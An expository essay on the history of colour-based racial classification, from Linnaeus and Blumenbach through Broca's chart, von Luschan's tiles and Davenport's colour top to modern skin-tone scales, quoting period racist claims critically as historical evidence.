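# Colour-based racial classification and its traces in modern skin-tone and image-analysis tools

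## Colour names for peoples and how colour becomes a number

A skin-colour scale is an ordered, finite set of reference colours or categories, and its user assigns each person's skin to one of them. Dermatologists use such scales in clinics, phone makers offer a row of skin tones for emoji, and engineers use scales to check whether a camera or face-recognition program works as well on dark skin as on light. Much earlier, in the eighteenth century, European naturalists began giving whole peoples colour names. From the 1860s, European anthropologists used paper charts, and later glass tiles and spinning discs, to record skin colour as numbers. Much of that work served to rank peoples. Whether today's tools inherit anything from it is a historical question, and the answer may differ from tool to tool.

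Lutz, Padzensky and Schafer, three University of Washington researchers, wanted to search a large collection of online images about the US-Mexico border by colour. In *Working with Color* (2024), they first trace where skin-colour categories came from. They begin with Johann Friedrich Blumenbach, an eighteenth-century German anatomist whom they call "the father of scientific racism". They say he paved the way for Felix von Luschan's early twentieth-century tiles for matching skin by eye. In their account, the Fitzpatrick scale, a 1975 dermatological classification of how skin burns and tans, then "directly adopted" von Luschan's scale, and emoji adopted Fitzpatrick's.

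"Paved the way" and "directly adopted" are very different claims. The second means that Fitzpatrick took something from the tiles, which records can confirm or refute. Documented descent here means that records show a later tool taking its categories, data or reference colours from an earlier one. Lutz and colleagues' own software is a clear example. It flags pictures that may contain people, starting from the colours of the Monk Skin Tone scale, a ten-colour scale that the sociologist Ellis Monk released with Google in 2022. Lutz and colleagues name the source and describe how they widened each colour to allow for shadow.

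Structural likeness is a resemblance in form or effect, without evidence that one tool came from the other. The Swedish naturalist Carl Linnaeus sorted humanity into four colours in 1735, and the Fitzpatrick classification had four skin types at first, as Mosca and Morrone (2023) recount in *Human Skin Pigmentation*. The matching number is not evidence that one scheme came from the other. Likeness can still matter, because a tool built from scratch may group people as badly as an old one did. A tool that does derive from an older one is not necessarily flawed, since a later user can keep the colours and drop the claims that came with them.

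### Linnaeus: four continents, four colours

In the first edition of *Systema naturae*, his classification of minerals, plants and animals, Linnaeus became the first naturalist to include humans in the animal kingdom. He listed four varieties: European white, American red, Asian tawny and African black. The Linnean Society's *Linnaeus and Race* traces these entries through the later editions and shows that the early versions were based mostly on geography. There were four varieties because Europeans then counted four continents. Linnaeus also matched each continent with a drink, using coffee, tea, beer and chocolate.

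The word "variety" also implied a weaker distinction than it may seem to, because Linnaeus used it for an unstable form that climate and surroundings could alter. In a botanical work of 1737 he listed white, rosy, tawny and black faces alongside crooked noses and fat and skinny people, and asked who "with a sane mind would be so frivolous" as to make separate species of them.

In the tenth edition, of 1758, Linnaeus expanded the four lines to five pages. He added two categories, for wild children and for "monstrous" people, and gave each of the original four a temperament, a character, a way of dressing and a form of government. The temperaments came from the old medical doctrine that the balance of four bodily fluids, or humours, determines a person's health and personality.

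| Variety (1758) | Skin colour | Temperament | Colour of the matching fluid | Behaviour | Governed by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Americanus | red | choleric | yellow (yellow bile) | unyielding, cheerful, free | custom |
| Europaeus | white | sanguine | red (blood) | light, wise, inventive | rites |
| Asiaticus | sallow | melancholic | black (black bile) | stern, haughty, greedy | opinions |
| Africanus | black | phlegmatic | white (phlegm) | sly, sluggish, neglectful | caprice |

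The second and fourth columns never match. The historian Staffan Müller-Wille, quoted by the Linnean Society, points out that a believer in the humours should have found the scheme fanciful, because it gives white people the red fluid and black people the white one. Linnaeus had laid a second set of four over the one he already had. Skott (2019), in *Human Taxonomies*, argues that much of the revision was prompted by new Swedish eyewitness reports from China and Southeast Asia, written by men with ties to the Swedish East India Company. But she also describes those reports as often inconclusive, and no traveller could have observed that a whole continent's people were melancholic.

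It is unclear whether Linnaeus meant the list as a ranking. Europeans came first in 1735, Asians in his lectures of the 1750s, and Americans in 1758, but Africans always came last, with the longest, most physical and most negative description. Contemporaries read the list as a hierarchy, and later authors made the hierarchy more rigid. An English translation of 1792 probably began the practice of presenting the four varieties as subspecies with three-part Latin names, a rank Linnaeus had not given them.

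Modern summaries tend to conflate the two editions. Mosca and Morrone, for instance, place the temperaments in the 1735 book. This suggests that Linnaeus introduced colour and character together, but he printed the colours alone for more than twenty years before adding the temperaments.

### Blumenbach: five varieties and a long argument

Blumenbach began with four varieties too, in his 1775 doctoral dissertation, *De generis humani varietate nativa* ("On the natural variety of mankind"). By the second edition, in 1781, he had five. He explained, in a passage Stephen Jay Gould reprints in *Geometer of Race*, that he had looked more closely at the nations of eastern Asia and America and found five "more consonant to nature". Michael adds in *Nuance Lost in Translation* that reports and some skulls brought back by explorers from the South Pacific persuaded him to separate Pacific peoples from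 other Asians.

Blumenbach introduced the famous names in the third edition, of 1795, and gave each a colour: Caucasian (white), Mongolian (yellow), Ethiopian (black), American (copper) and Malay (tawny). Colour was one of several characters he listed, along with hair, skull, nose, lips and chin. He warned that one or two characters were never enough to classify anyone, and that even the full combination had countless exceptions. He placed the Caucasian variety in the middle, the Mongolian and Ethiopian at two extremes, and the American and Malay between the middle and the extremes. He also took white to be humanity's original colour, reasoning that white skin easily turns brown while dark skin hardly ever turns white.

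Scholars disagree about how to interpret that middle position. Scientific racism is the use of scientific methods or authority to claim that humanity divides into natural races of unequal worth or ability. Samuel George Morton, a Philadelphia physician, is the standard example. As *The fault in his seeds* recounts, he measured the volume of hundreds of skulls, treated volume as a measure of intelligence, and ranked the races by it, which gave slaveholders a scientific-looking argument. *Prioritizing precision*, a set of guidelines for microbiome researchers, places Blumenbach near the start of the same history because he turned an existing geographical order into "a hierarchy of worth" based on beauty. Gould and the historian Londa Schiebinger had earlier made similar arguments.

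Michael thinks these critics were misled by a faulty translation. Most of them relied on the 1865 English version by Thomas Bendyshe, a vice-president of the Anthropological Society of London, whose founder believed Africans to be intellectually inferior. One chapter gives Mongolians an "apish" nose, apparently because someone mistook the Latin *simus* (flat) for *simius* (ape). Six earlier English versions have "flat". So does another chapter of Bendyshe's volume, which leads Michael to suspect that it had two translators. Bendyshe also used "beautiful" for several Latin words that meant graceful, elegant or symmetrical, and dropped a phrase in which Blumenbach called sorting people by skin colour arbitrary. *Blumenbach classifies humanity (1795)*, Bowersox's source page for students, still reprints Bendyshe's text, including the "apish" nose.

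Blumenbach collected books by African-born authors such as the poet Phillis Wheatley and concluded that the mental capacities of Africans "are not inferior to the rest of the human race". He opposed slavery and insisted that all humans were one species, while colleagues argued for several.

Michael's case is strong on the insults but weaker on the structure. No retranslation moves the Caucasians out of the centre, and even in the early versions he prefers, Blumenbach praises the Caucasian face as the most handsome, by "our" standards of symmetry. The University of Göttingen's *Blumenbach and the concept of race* takes a middle position that is probably about right. Blumenbach proposed no hierarchy of the varieties, and "degeneration", his word for how they arose, then meant adaptation to a new climate and diet. But his idea of beauty was Eurocentric, and later writers used it to justify racist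 rankings. *Blumenbach and the concept of race* also calls Bendyshe's translation deliberately deceptive, which goes further than the evidence, since nobody knows who translated which chapter. A University of Göttingen page on Blumenbach's skull collection goes too far in another direction by denying that he founded a "racial theory". As support, it cites the four varieties of 1775 but omits the five of 1795.

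"Father of scientific racism" is therefore a poor description of Blumenbach, who denied unequal ability in print. Lutz and colleagues' charge that he proclaimed an "evolutionary superiority" of white people fits even worse, because his theory was not evolutionary. He is better described as having made categories that other people could rank. In *Blumenbach's Racial Classification* (March 2026), De Angelis treats him as an uncompromising opponent of the main political form of racism in his day, whose ideas overt racists later picked up. More important for the ancestry of modern tools, Blumenbach had five colour words but no swatches, numbers or procedure for matching anyone's skin, so a later scale could have taken names and groupings from him but not colours.

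### Where one colour stops and the next begins

Blumenbach conceded that human varieties shade into one another so gradually that only "very arbitrary limits" can separate them. The biology of skin colour supports this. Mosca and Morrone explain that everybody has about the same number of the cells that make melanin, the main skin pigment. People differ in the number, size and spread of the packets that carry the pigment, and in the mix of brown-black and reddish-yellow melanin inside them. Very dark skin can hold up to five times as many packets as fair skin. Sun exposure also changes skin colour. All of these differences are matters of degree, so none of them marks a boundary between classes of people.

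Anyone who wants classes therefore has to choose the boundaries between them. Suppose ten imaginary people are measured only for skin tone (how light or dark the skin looks) on a scale from 0 (black) to 100 (white). Their values are 30, 35, 39, 44, 48, 52, 57, 61, 66 and 70. Here are two ways to divide them into three classes.

| Boundaries | Dark | Medium | Light |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 and 60 | 30, 35, 39 | 44, 48, 52, 57 | 61, 66, 70 |
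| 50 and 65 | 30, 35, 39, 44, 48 | 52, 57, 61 | 66, 70 |

Three of the ten people change class only because the boundaries differ. The first pair of boundaries separates the people at 39 and 44, who are five points apart, but groups together those at 44 and 57, who are thirteen apart. The choice of boundaries also affects error rates calculated by class. Suppose a face detector misses two people, the ones at 44 and 48. With the first boundaries, it misses half of the medium group and no dark-skinned people. With the second, it misses two of the five dark-skinned people and nobody else.

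Classes can still be useful even though skin colour is continuous. Shoe sizes also divide a continuous quantity, and they work because the divisions suit their purpose. But any set of skin categories depends on someone's decision about where to divide the range, so it is fair to ask who made that decision and for what purpose.

### One brown in three colour spaces

The lightness values above were single numbers, but a full colour needs three. A colour space is a coordinate system that defines what those three numbers mean. Three colour spaces matter for skin, and one medium brown is enough to compare them.

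| Colour space | The three coordinates | The same brown |
|---|---|---|
| RGB | red, green and blue light, each from 0 to 255 | 153, 102, 51 |
| HSV | hue (an angle), saturation, value | 30°, 67%, 60% |
| CIELAB | lightness L\*, green-to-red a\*, blue-to-yellow b\* | 47.6, 15.4, 36.5 |

RGB describes a colour by how much red, green and blue light a screen should emit. This suits machines but is awkward for people, since few of us could guess that 153, 102, 51 is brown.

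HSV rearranges the same information. Value is the largest of the three RGB numbers divided by the maximum possible, 255, so here it is 153/255, or 60%. Saturation is the gap between the largest and smallest numbers, divided by the largest, which gives (153 − 51)/153, or 67%. Hue is a position on a colour wheel with red at 0°, yellow at 60° and blue at 240°. When red is the largest number, the formula is 60 × (green − blue)/(largest − smallest). Here that gives 60 × 51/102, or 30°, which is orange, so brown is a dark orange. If a shadow halves all three RGB numbers, only value changes, dropping to 30%, which makes HSV convenient for picking out a colour in uneven light. Lutz and colleagues prefer HSV because RGB can place browns and pinks close together although people see them as quite different.

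HSV represents lightness poorly. Pure yellow and pure blue both have a value of 100%, although yellow looks much lighter. CIELAB's designers based it on human vision, so that equal distances between coordinates look like roughly equal differences in colour. It gives yellow a lightness, L\*, of 97 and blue an L\* of 32. To find L\*, a program undoes the screen's encoding, adds up the red, green and blue light with weights for how bright each looks, and takes a cube root, because the eye is more sensitive to small differences among dark colours than among light ones. The brown reflects about 16.5% as much light as white, so L\* = 116 × ∛0.165 − 16, or 47.6. The other two coordinates come from similar cube roots. Both are positive for this brown, which places it on the red and yellow sides.

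L\* runs from 0 to 100, like the scale for the ten imaginary people, so this brown can be classified in the same way. It is medium with boundaries at 40 and 60, but dark with boundaries at 50 and 65. A better colour space gives a better number, but someone still has to choose the boundaries. A pixel of 153, 102, 51 might also be dark skin in bright light or lighter skin in shade, and none of the three sets of coordinates can distinguish the two because they describe only the pixel.

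## Paper charts and glass tiles for matching skin

Nineteenth-century anthropologists had no instrument that could measure skin colour as a set of coordinates, so they matched it by eye. An observer held numbered colour samples next to a person's skin and recorded the number of the closest match. The procedure barely changed up to the 1950s and, according to *The face as folded object*, a study of race in forensic genetics, remained the main way of classifying skin colour in physical anthropology until then.

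### Broca's chart

Paul Broca, the French anatomist who founded the Société d'anthropologie de Paris, wanted observers to stop describing colour in everyday words. He started with eyes, as Dias (1999) recounts in *La fiabilité de l'œil* ("The reliability of the eye"). John Beddoe, an English physician, had sorted eyes into dark, neutral and light. Broca objected in 1863 that only Beddoe, or someone who had watched him at work, could apply these classes reliably. He argued that observers would agree about the extremes but disagree about anything near the middle. To give everyone the same samples, he drew up 20 for eyes and, in 1864, another 34 for skin and hair. The combined chart appeared in 1865, with the eye colours numbered 1 to 20 and the skin and hair colours 21 to 54.

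Rossi, in *Ten Short Notes on Color, Anthropology, and Makeup*, describes how Broca chose his 34 standard colours. He worked from published descriptions and several hundred samples taken from people of different races, ages and sexes. One colleague supplied albino hair, and another gave him access to a large hair collection. To standardise the colours, Broca enlisted Perret, from the Gobelins tapestry works in Paris, who had helped the chemist Michel-Eugène Chevreul, the factory's director of dyes, compile a general colour system for the factory. Chevreul taught that any colour can pass to white or black through imperceptible steps, and Broca had already arranged his eye colours on that principle, in parallel rows from dark to light.

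Broca first planned separate charts for skin and hair, but the colours overlapped so much that he put them on one. Some people who saw early versions could see no difference between colours with different numbers.

Broca intended observers to use the chart to match each person to the nearest fixed type, and he accepted that this would lose detail about the person's exact colour. A painter, he wrote, needs the most delicate shades because he wants a likeness, whereas the anthropologist studies individuals only to characterise groups.

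### Taking a reading

An observer first had to choose a patch of skin. Beddoe took Broca's chart on a voyage around the world in 1885 and read colours from skin that the sun was least likely to have altered, such as on the upper arm. British instructions for travellers later recommended the outer side of the upper arm for people who wore clothes, and told travellers to record whichever site they used.

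Modern measurements show how much the body site matters. Lipnick, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison of methods for characterizing skin pigment diversity in research cohorts*, studied 789 adults in San Francisco, partly with a spectrophotometer, a device that measures the light a surface reflects. They expressed the results as the individual typology angle (ITA), which combines the lightness and yellowness of skin in CIELAB and is higher for lighter skin. The average was about 10° on the forehead and 27° on the inner upper arm. When they defined "dark" as below −30°, 13.6% of participants were dark by their forehead readings but only 5.1% by their inner-arm readings. Arm readings from one population therefore cannot be compared with face readings from another. Beddoe's preferred spot, the upper arm, would also have tanned among people who left their arms bare.

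The comparison depended on the light. For judging eye colour, Paul Topinard, Broca's assistant, ruled out artificial light and required the subject to face the daylight and the observer to have his back to it. Dias points out that such rules covered light and distance but not the observer's tired eyes, short sight or colour blindness.

Finally, the observer wrote down the number. If a person's skin colour fell between two samples, British travellers were to enter both numbers. The entry went on a printed form that also had spaces for the person's sex, age, tribe and locality.

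Beddoe ranked three populations by skin colour from six matches to a single sample, which is thin evidence. The sample, number 42, was the darkest match he found on covered skin, and he called it a deep reddish yellow, "far removed from black". He recorded it in its pure form once among 35 New Guinea men, twice among people from the New Hebrides and three times among Australians. He thought this a fair picture of how the three "races, if I may call them so" compared, with the Australians darkest and the New Guinea men lightest.

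### Faded paper and a faulty reprint

Broca knew that light would change his printed colours. In 1864 he advised checking the plate every two or three years and restoring any altered colours in later printings. This protected new copies but not the charts travellers already had. The originals discoloured badly, and in the 1880s, after Broca's death, Topinard began re-creating a small subset of the colours.

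Reprinting also caused errors. In 1874 the British field guide *Notes and Queries on Anthropology* reproduced the chart with Broca's help. Beddoe later compared the British samples with the French ones and listed the differences, which Rossi quotes in full. They are grouped below.

| How the British sample differed | Chart numbers |
|---|---|
| Lighter | 25, 29, 33, 36, 45 |
| Lighter, with a change of hue or greyness | 22 (yellower), 28 (redder), 32 (pinker), 38 (less grey) |
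| Different mainly in hue or strength of colour | 24 (grey instead of pink), 30 (less red), 31 (a less deep red, perhaps slightly yellow), 52 (yellower, less grey) |
| Darker and greyer | 46 |
| Missing | 53, 54 |

Fourteen of the 34 samples differed and two were absent. Nine samples were lighter in the British chart and only one was darker, so averaging over many people would not have cancelled out the errors, as it tends to do with random ones. To match the same skin, a traveller with the British chart would often have needed a darker sample than a traveller with the French one. Beddoe published his list in 1890, when both charts were well over a decade old, so some of the differences may have arisen because one or both charts changed colour after printing.

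Topinard had a more basic complaint. The chart was designed to characterise groups, but a traveller might come home with a hundred colour readings that went unused because nobody could combine them into a result for the group. The numbers were only labels. The average of 22 and 44 is 33, but nothing guaranteed that sample 33 looked like a blend of the other two.

Topinard preferred a few broad classes. He used ten for skin, each described in words: coal-black, sooty black, reddish brown, yellowish brown, red, yellow and four kinds of white. British instructions recommended this list as easier to use, though they described Broca's numbers as a fair match for skin and practically useless for hair. Travellers were using colour words again thirty years after Broca had tried to get rid of them, now with a plate of ten coloured samples to illustrate them.

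### Mosaic and glass

When Broca first presented his reference colours for eyes, his colleagues debated whether he should have used watercolour, oil paint or enamel. Broca conceded that only enamel could reproduce the shine and transparency of an eye, but he kept to watercolour because he wanted points of reference rather than likenesses.

Francis Galton, an English statistician, came back to hard materials in 1887 because they last. The colours of ancient mosaics had impressed him in Rome, so he visited the Vatican workshop that supplied material for new ones. He reported that it had 40,000 bins of coloured material and had classified 10,752 of the colours. About 500 matched what he called the "flesh tints" of European nations.

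Galton proposed a small slab set with six colours, labelled A to F, to match the samples that Topinard was trying to save from Broca's chart. Museums and anthropological institutes would keep the slabs as permanent standards and have painted copies made for travellers as needed. Anyone who suspected that a copy had faded could check it against the slab. Six colours would have covered much less than Broca's 34. Galton also worried about the price, but a colleague thought that an English tile maker could make the slabs if Rome proved too expensive.

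Neither the British institute nor the Paris society ever produced permanent standards. The anthropologist Franz Boas still cited Galton's samples as a model in 1917, but he said it was "impossible to obtain a numerical standard of color" and that one could only get a set of samples as a guide. His reservation applies to every instrument described so far.

Felix von Luschan, an anthropologist at Berlin's ethnographic museum, produced a lasting set of small opaque glass tiles, numbered 1 to 36. Observers used them in the same way as Broca's chart. Von Luschan doubted that colour was a sound basis for dividing people into races, but many users of his tiles did not share his doubts.

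Accounts differ on when von Luschan made his glass tiles. Rossi writes that he published the set in 1905, but the museum caption for a surviving set at Harvard dates it to about 1900, and *The face as folded object* places the tiles in the late 1800s. The British journal *Man* carried a one-page item under the tiles' German name, *Hautfarbentafel*, in 1905, which supports Rossi's publication date, though von Luschan could have had sets made some years earlier.

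Bernat, Bromberg and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying the spectrum*, call the tiles the first physical skin-tone targets of modern times. This is true only if paper charts are excluded, because Broca's chart preceded the tiles by about forty years.

Glass tiles did not fade, but a tile that matched skin under one lamp could still look different from it under another. Colour scientists call this metamerism. It occurs because two surfaces can reflect different mixtures of wavelengths that look the same under a particular light. Bernat and colleagues demonstrated it with Pantone's current skin-tone guide, in which many chips reflect much more light than skin does at the red end of the spectrum, beyond about 620 nanometres. A chip may therefore match a person's arm in daylight but look wrong under a warm bulb, which gives off a larger share of red light.

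Bernat and colleagues did not test von Luschan's tiles, which went out of production more than 70 years ago. The tiles probably had the same weakness to some degree, because glass is also a different material from skin. An observer who matched by lamplight could have chosen a different tile from one who matched outdoors. Topinard came close to this point in 1886, when he wrote that eyes, hair and skin have their own shades, which the colouring materials of art and industry rarely reproduce.

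### A brewer's instrument and the measurement of reflected light

The tintometer, another instrument that anthropologists borrowed, came from the beer trade. J. W. Lovibond, an English brewer, noticed that the best-tasting beer was always golden amber and that it turned reddish as the flavour declined. In the 1880s he patented a viewer in which the user compared a sample with slips of red, yellow and blue glass in graded depths. Anthropology Now's *The Tintometer, Anthropology and the Science of Color* describes the care he took over lighting and observers. He specified the white light of a sea fog on Salisbury Plain, away from the smoke of towns. His trained observers spent two years agreeing on the standards and had to stop at the first sign of fatigue.

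Unlike Broca's and von Luschan's numbers, Lovibond's also measured an amount of colour and could be added. Red slips 1 and 2, seen together, were as deep as red slip 3. A skin tile numbered 20, by contrast, did not represent twice as much colour as a tile numbered 10.

In 1898 the British zoologist A. C. Haddon took a tintometer to the Torres Strait, between Australia and New Guinea, to test colour vision rather than record skin colour. He compared 18 islanders with 18 Englishmen and found that the islanders generally did better, partly, he guessed, because two of the Englishmen had mild red-green colour blindness. His result is a reason to read old skin data with caution, because European men did most of the matching and the method did not require them to test their own colour vision.

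Others later adapted the tintometer to skin. Rowntree and Brown built a version with nine colour scales for medical use. Researchers who tried a Lovibond instrument on skin found that it showed colours as less saturated than spectrophotometers did. All these colour-matching devices still relied on a person to decide when two colours matched.

Reflectance instruments replaced matching by eye. The operator presses a probe against the skin, and the instrument shines light on it and measures how much comes back. A spectrophotometer does this in many narrow bands of wavelength. A tristimulus colorimeter uses three broader channels modelled on human vision, and a narrow-band reflectometer measures a few wavelengths chosen for particular pigments. *Comparison of narrow-band reflectance spectroscopy and tristimulus colorimetry* tested handheld devices of the last two kinds on skin and hair.

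A common result is the melanin index, which one current device calculates as

M = 100 × log₁₀(1/R),

where R is the fraction of deep red light, at 655 nanometres, that the skin reflects. Blood absorbs little light at that wavelength, so most of the loss comes from melanin. Skin that reflects half of the light has an index of 30, skin that reflects a quarter has 60, and every further halving adds another 30. Manufacturers use different wavelengths and formulas, as Bernat and colleagues warn, so an index from one device may not be comparable with an index from another.

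Anthropologists began using reflectance instruments in the field in the 1950s, and by the end of the decade they had published surveys from southern Nigeria and Bengal. In *On the Logic, Method and Scientific Diversity of Technical Systems*, Beatty (2017) divides the history of skin measurement into four eras: matching with words, matching by eye, spectrometry and digital image analysis. The eras overlap a good deal. A study of Martinique using von Luschan's tiles appeared in 1963, and Lipnick and colleagues recently used a printed copy of his scale in hospital research.

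The newer instruments have their own sources of error. *Melanometry for objective evaluation of skin pigmentation in pulse oximetry studies*, a review of melanin-measuring devices, lists body site, temperature, lighting and differences between instruments among the things that affect repeatability. When Lipnick and colleagues measured the same forehead three times in a row with a spectrophotometer, the angles typically differed by less than 1°. When people came back on other days, often months later, their individual readings spanned about 12° on average. Some of that variation is presumably real change in the skin.

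### Testing the tiles

Researchers could check the tiles against reflectance instruments. *Correlation between skin color evaluation by skin color scale chart* (2014) compared a von Luschan chart with a narrow-band reflectometer. The researchers took 208 readings, at four places on the forearms of each of 52 people. The correlation between chart number and melanin index was 0.90, where 1 would mean the points lie exactly on a straight line.

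The correlation of 0.90 between chart number and melanin index is strong for a method that costs almost nothing. Squaring it gives 0.81, so the chart number accounts for about four-fifths of the variation in the index. But readings from the same person are not independent, and the participants' chart numbers ran only from 14 to 33, so the light end of the scale was not tested. The chart number also correlated at 0.86 with a redness index, so either it tracked more than melanin or the two indices overlap.

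Swiatoniowski, Quillen and colleagues (2013), in *Comparing von Luschan skin color tiles and modern spectrophotometry*, wanted to make old readings usable. They measured 246 people with a broad range of skin colours on the forehead, the inner upper arms and the backs of the hands, using both the tiles and a spectrophotometer. From the results they derived a formula for estimating the melanin index from a tile number T. It has the form

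M = a + bT + cT²,

where a, b and c are constants fitted to the data. They used a jackknife analysis, which repeats a calculation while leaving out part of the data each time, so that a few unusual people cannot determine the answer unnoticed.

Because of the squared term, moving from tile T to the next tile changes the melanin estimate by b + c(2T + 1), which depends on where on the scale the step falls. Steps between tiles are therefore unequal in melanin, and averaging raw tile numbers is misleading, much as Topinard complained of with Broca's chart. Converting the readings with the formula before averaging them avoids this problem. Swiatoniowski and colleagues consider the formula most valuable for populations that have died out, been displaced or mixed with others, because tile readings may be the only record of their skin colour. However, it cannot correct errors caused by poor light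 or careless observers a century ago, which may be common in the old tables.

Some neighbouring tiles are also too similar in colour to tell apart. Lipnick and colleagues calculated the CIELAB distance between neighbouring colours on three scales, treating any distance below 2 as invisible to the eye. Ten of the von Luschan categories failed this test, while none on the Monk scale did. They used published or measured colour values and a paper printout, not original glass, but a rough calculation suggests why the problem arises. Their von Luschan colours range in lightness from 88.6 to 28.9, which averages only 1.7 units per step over 35 steps, so neighbouring tiles must also differ somewhat in hue before anyone can tell them apart. An error of one tile hardly affects a correlation like the one from 2014, but it matters more to anyone who treats a one-tile difference between two groups as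 a finding.

Investigators who used von Luschan's tiles in the first half of the twentieth century often gave different readings for the same person. *Evaluating skin tone scales for dermatologic dataset labeling* measured this kind of disagreement on newer scales by having two people independently match patients' skin in a clinic. It scored their agreement from 0, the level expected by chance, to 1, with partial credit for near misses. Agreement was 0.75 on the ten-colour Monk scale. On the Pantone guide, where users judge depth of pigment and undertone separately, it was 0.45 for depth and 0.37 for undertone. Von Luschan's tiles also offer many choices that vary in both darkness and hue, so agreement on them may well be closer to the Pantone figures.

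Some disagreement comes from the observer's beliefs. *Seeing Skin Tone Differently* cites work by Cook and colleagues showing that surrounding colours and a person's perceived race can both distort judgements of facial skin tone. An anthropologist matching skin in the field could see the whole person and often had the name of a tribe on his form. If his beliefs about that person's race influenced his choice between two nearly identical tiles, his readings were not independent evidence about race.

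## The colour top and the racial claims built on colour readings

Von Luschan's tiles limited an observer to 36 skin colours. Charles Davenport, who directed a research station at Cold Spring Harbor, New York, wanted finer distinctions. He was a prominent American supporter of eugenics, the movement to improve human heredity by influencing who has children. Rossi recounts that Davenport measured skin colour with the Color Top, a toy that the board-game maker Milton Bradley sold to schools to teach children how colours mix.

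### How the top produced a reading

The top was a flat wooden disc with a spindle through its centre and a hundred marks around its edge. The observer laid coloured paper discs on it, overlapping them so that a wedge of each stayed visible. Davenport used black, red, yellow and white. When the top spun, the wedges blurred into a single colour, an average of the four papers weighted by how much of the circle each one filled. The observer spun the top beside a person's arm, adjusted the papers with small forceps and spun it again until the blend matched the skin. The reading was the share of the circle that each paper filled.

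In *Heredity of Skin Color in Negro-White Crosses* (1913), Davenport wrote that an observer in good light could readily tell N55, R40, W5 from N53, R42, W5. N stands for black, so in the first reading black fills 55% of the circle, red 40% and white 5%, with no yellow showing. To get the second, the user lets the red paper cover another two hundredths of the circle, or 7.2°, at the expense of the black. Suppose that the black paper reflects 5% of the light, the red 15% and the white 80%. The first blend then reflects

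0.55 × 5 + 0.40 × 15 + 0.05 × 80 = 12.75%

of the light, and the second reflects 12.95%. The second is slightly redder but hardly any lighter. If the two hundredths had gone to white instead of red, the blend would have reflected 14.25%. A point of N therefore has no fixed effect on how dark the skin looks, because the effect depends on which paper takes the place of the black.

Davenport mainly tracked N, the share of black, because he wanted to count the hereditary factors for dark pigment and used N as his measure of that pigment. But blends with the same N can reflect different amounts of light. Davenport recorded N35, R28, Y10, W27 for one man and N35, R36, Y15, W14 for his ten-year-old daughter. If yellow paper reflects 50% of the light and the other papers reflect the percentages given above, the father's blend reflects about 33% of the light and the daughter's about 26%.

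Milton Bradley's full set of papers included blue, so it made sense to label black N rather than B. Rossi argues that for Davenport N also meant "Negro", since he kept it when he had no blue paper, while other researchers in that position wrote B or Bk. The letter alone proves little, because it came with the toy. The table headings in Davenport's book are better evidence, because they describe parents as having or lacking a "factor for negro N", which merges a paper colour, a pigment and a people.

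The top was as sensitive to lighting as the charts and tiles. Florence Danielson, the field worker who took nearly all the readings, sometimes had to measure men near sunset, after they came home from work. Davenport admitted that in poor light N54, R34, Y6, W6 did not look strikingly different from N48, R40, Y6, W6. That is an error of six points in N, three times the difference he had used to advertise the method. He also said he was satisfied from his own tests that two practised observers would agree closely, but he gave no figures.

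Other anthropologists, including some Black scholars, adopted the top, though some found it fiddly and went back to the tiles. H. A. Bowman, a supporter, argued in 1930 that the top "raises no resentment in the subject", whereas the tiles always made people aware that their skin was being compared with a white standard. Rossi points out that the top only hid the comparison. People no longer saw a row of colours running from white to black, but the form now had a column for N.

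### Davenport's families

Davenport wanted to know whether the skin colours of a Black and a white parent blend permanently in their descendants or can separate again in later generations. Southern US states banned marriages between Black and white people, and he thought family histories there were hard to obtain or unreliable. He therefore sent Danielson to Bermuda and Jamaica, and a second field worker supplied records of a few families from Louisiana. Danielson visited people at home, wrote down their family trees, had them roll up a sleeve and spun the top beside skin that clothing usually covered.

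Davenport based his theory on 32 people whose parents each had one Black and one white parent. Two of the 32 had skin in the range he called white. In the genetics of his day, a child receives one copy of each gene from each parent, and a parent with two different copies is equally likely to pass on either. If a single gene controlled dark pigment, a child of two such parents would have a ½ × ½, or ¼, chance of receiving no "dark" copy, so about eight of the 32 should have been white. With two genes the chance is 1/16, which gives two people. Davenport concluded that there were two genes, A and B, each present in two copies, so a person could have from zero to four "dark" copies.

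| "Dark" copies | Davenport's class | Approximate share of N | Peak in the Bermuda readings | Expected among children of two first-generation mixed parents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | white | 0–11% | 5% | 1 in 16 |
| 1 | light-coloured | 12–25% | 18% | 4 in 16 |
| 2 | medium-coloured | 26–40% | 35% | 6 in 16 |
| 3 | dark-coloured | 41–55% | 46% | 4 in 16 |
| 4 | black | 56% or more | 70% | 1 in 16 |

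He then used each parent's N to estimate how many dark copies that parent had, predicted the mix of children for every kind of couple, and compared the predictions with 631 actual children. He called the result "conclusive testimony" to his hypothesis.

The evidence for Davenport's theory was weak. He had set the class boundaries by looking for peaks in the Bermuda readings, then tested the theory partly on the same people. He could also adjust his predictions. Under his theory, some medium-coloured couples should have had children in all five classes and others in only three. Since he could not always tell the two kinds of couple apart, he assumed there were equal numbers of each.

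His readings of people who, as far as anyone knew, had only African ancestry were a more serious problem. By his theory they should all have had four dark copies. But their N values formed two clusters, one in the 70s and one at 45 to 49, and the lower cluster falls in the class for three copies. The clusters merged when he added N and R, and he suggested that the groups differed in how much the thickness of their skin hid the red of the blood. If so, N was partly a measure of skin thickness, and counting pigment genes from it was unreliable.

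A person's class could also change with age. A doctor in New York measured a baby of African descent at N37 twelve hours after birth and N43 two days later, so the child went from medium-coloured to dark-coloured. Davenport used this effect to explain why he found fewer dark children than he had predicted.

Davenport explained other children who did not fit his theory by doubting who their fathers were. One girl had a reading of N50, although her father was in the white class and her mother in the medium one. Both parents insisted that she was theirs. Davenport wrote, "It is impossible to admit the legitimacy of this child", and cited her tightly curled hair as further evidence. He had prepared readers for such cases by citing Jamaican figures showing that about 60% of births took place outside marriage and quoting a remark about the "invincible unchastity of the race". But a birth outside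 marriage does not show that the mother named the wrong father. Some of his suspicions may have been correct, but he raised them about children who did not fit, which made the theory look better than it was.

Some of Davenport's findings contradicted racial beliefs of the time. Broca, who made the first numbered skin chart, had argued that humans were not a single species, on the grounds that couples of different races had infertile descendants. Davenport found that families with two mixed parents averaged 4.4 children, the same as the other families in his study. He also found no good evidence for the popular story that a white-looking person with a Black ancestor might have a black-skinned child with a white partner, a fear that he noted troubled many marriages. In the same discussion, though, he argued that his genetics justified laws that defined who was white by the fraction of African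 ancestry, at least for skin colour.

### What later geneticists made of it

Stern (1947) noted in *The Skin Color of Children from White By Near-White Marriages* that most textbooks still presented the two-gene theory of 1913. Stern credited Davenport and his wife Gertrude with first proposing, in 1910, that several genes were involved. They guessed then that there were "perhaps a myriad" of hereditary determiners, which was closer to the truth than the two-gene theory.

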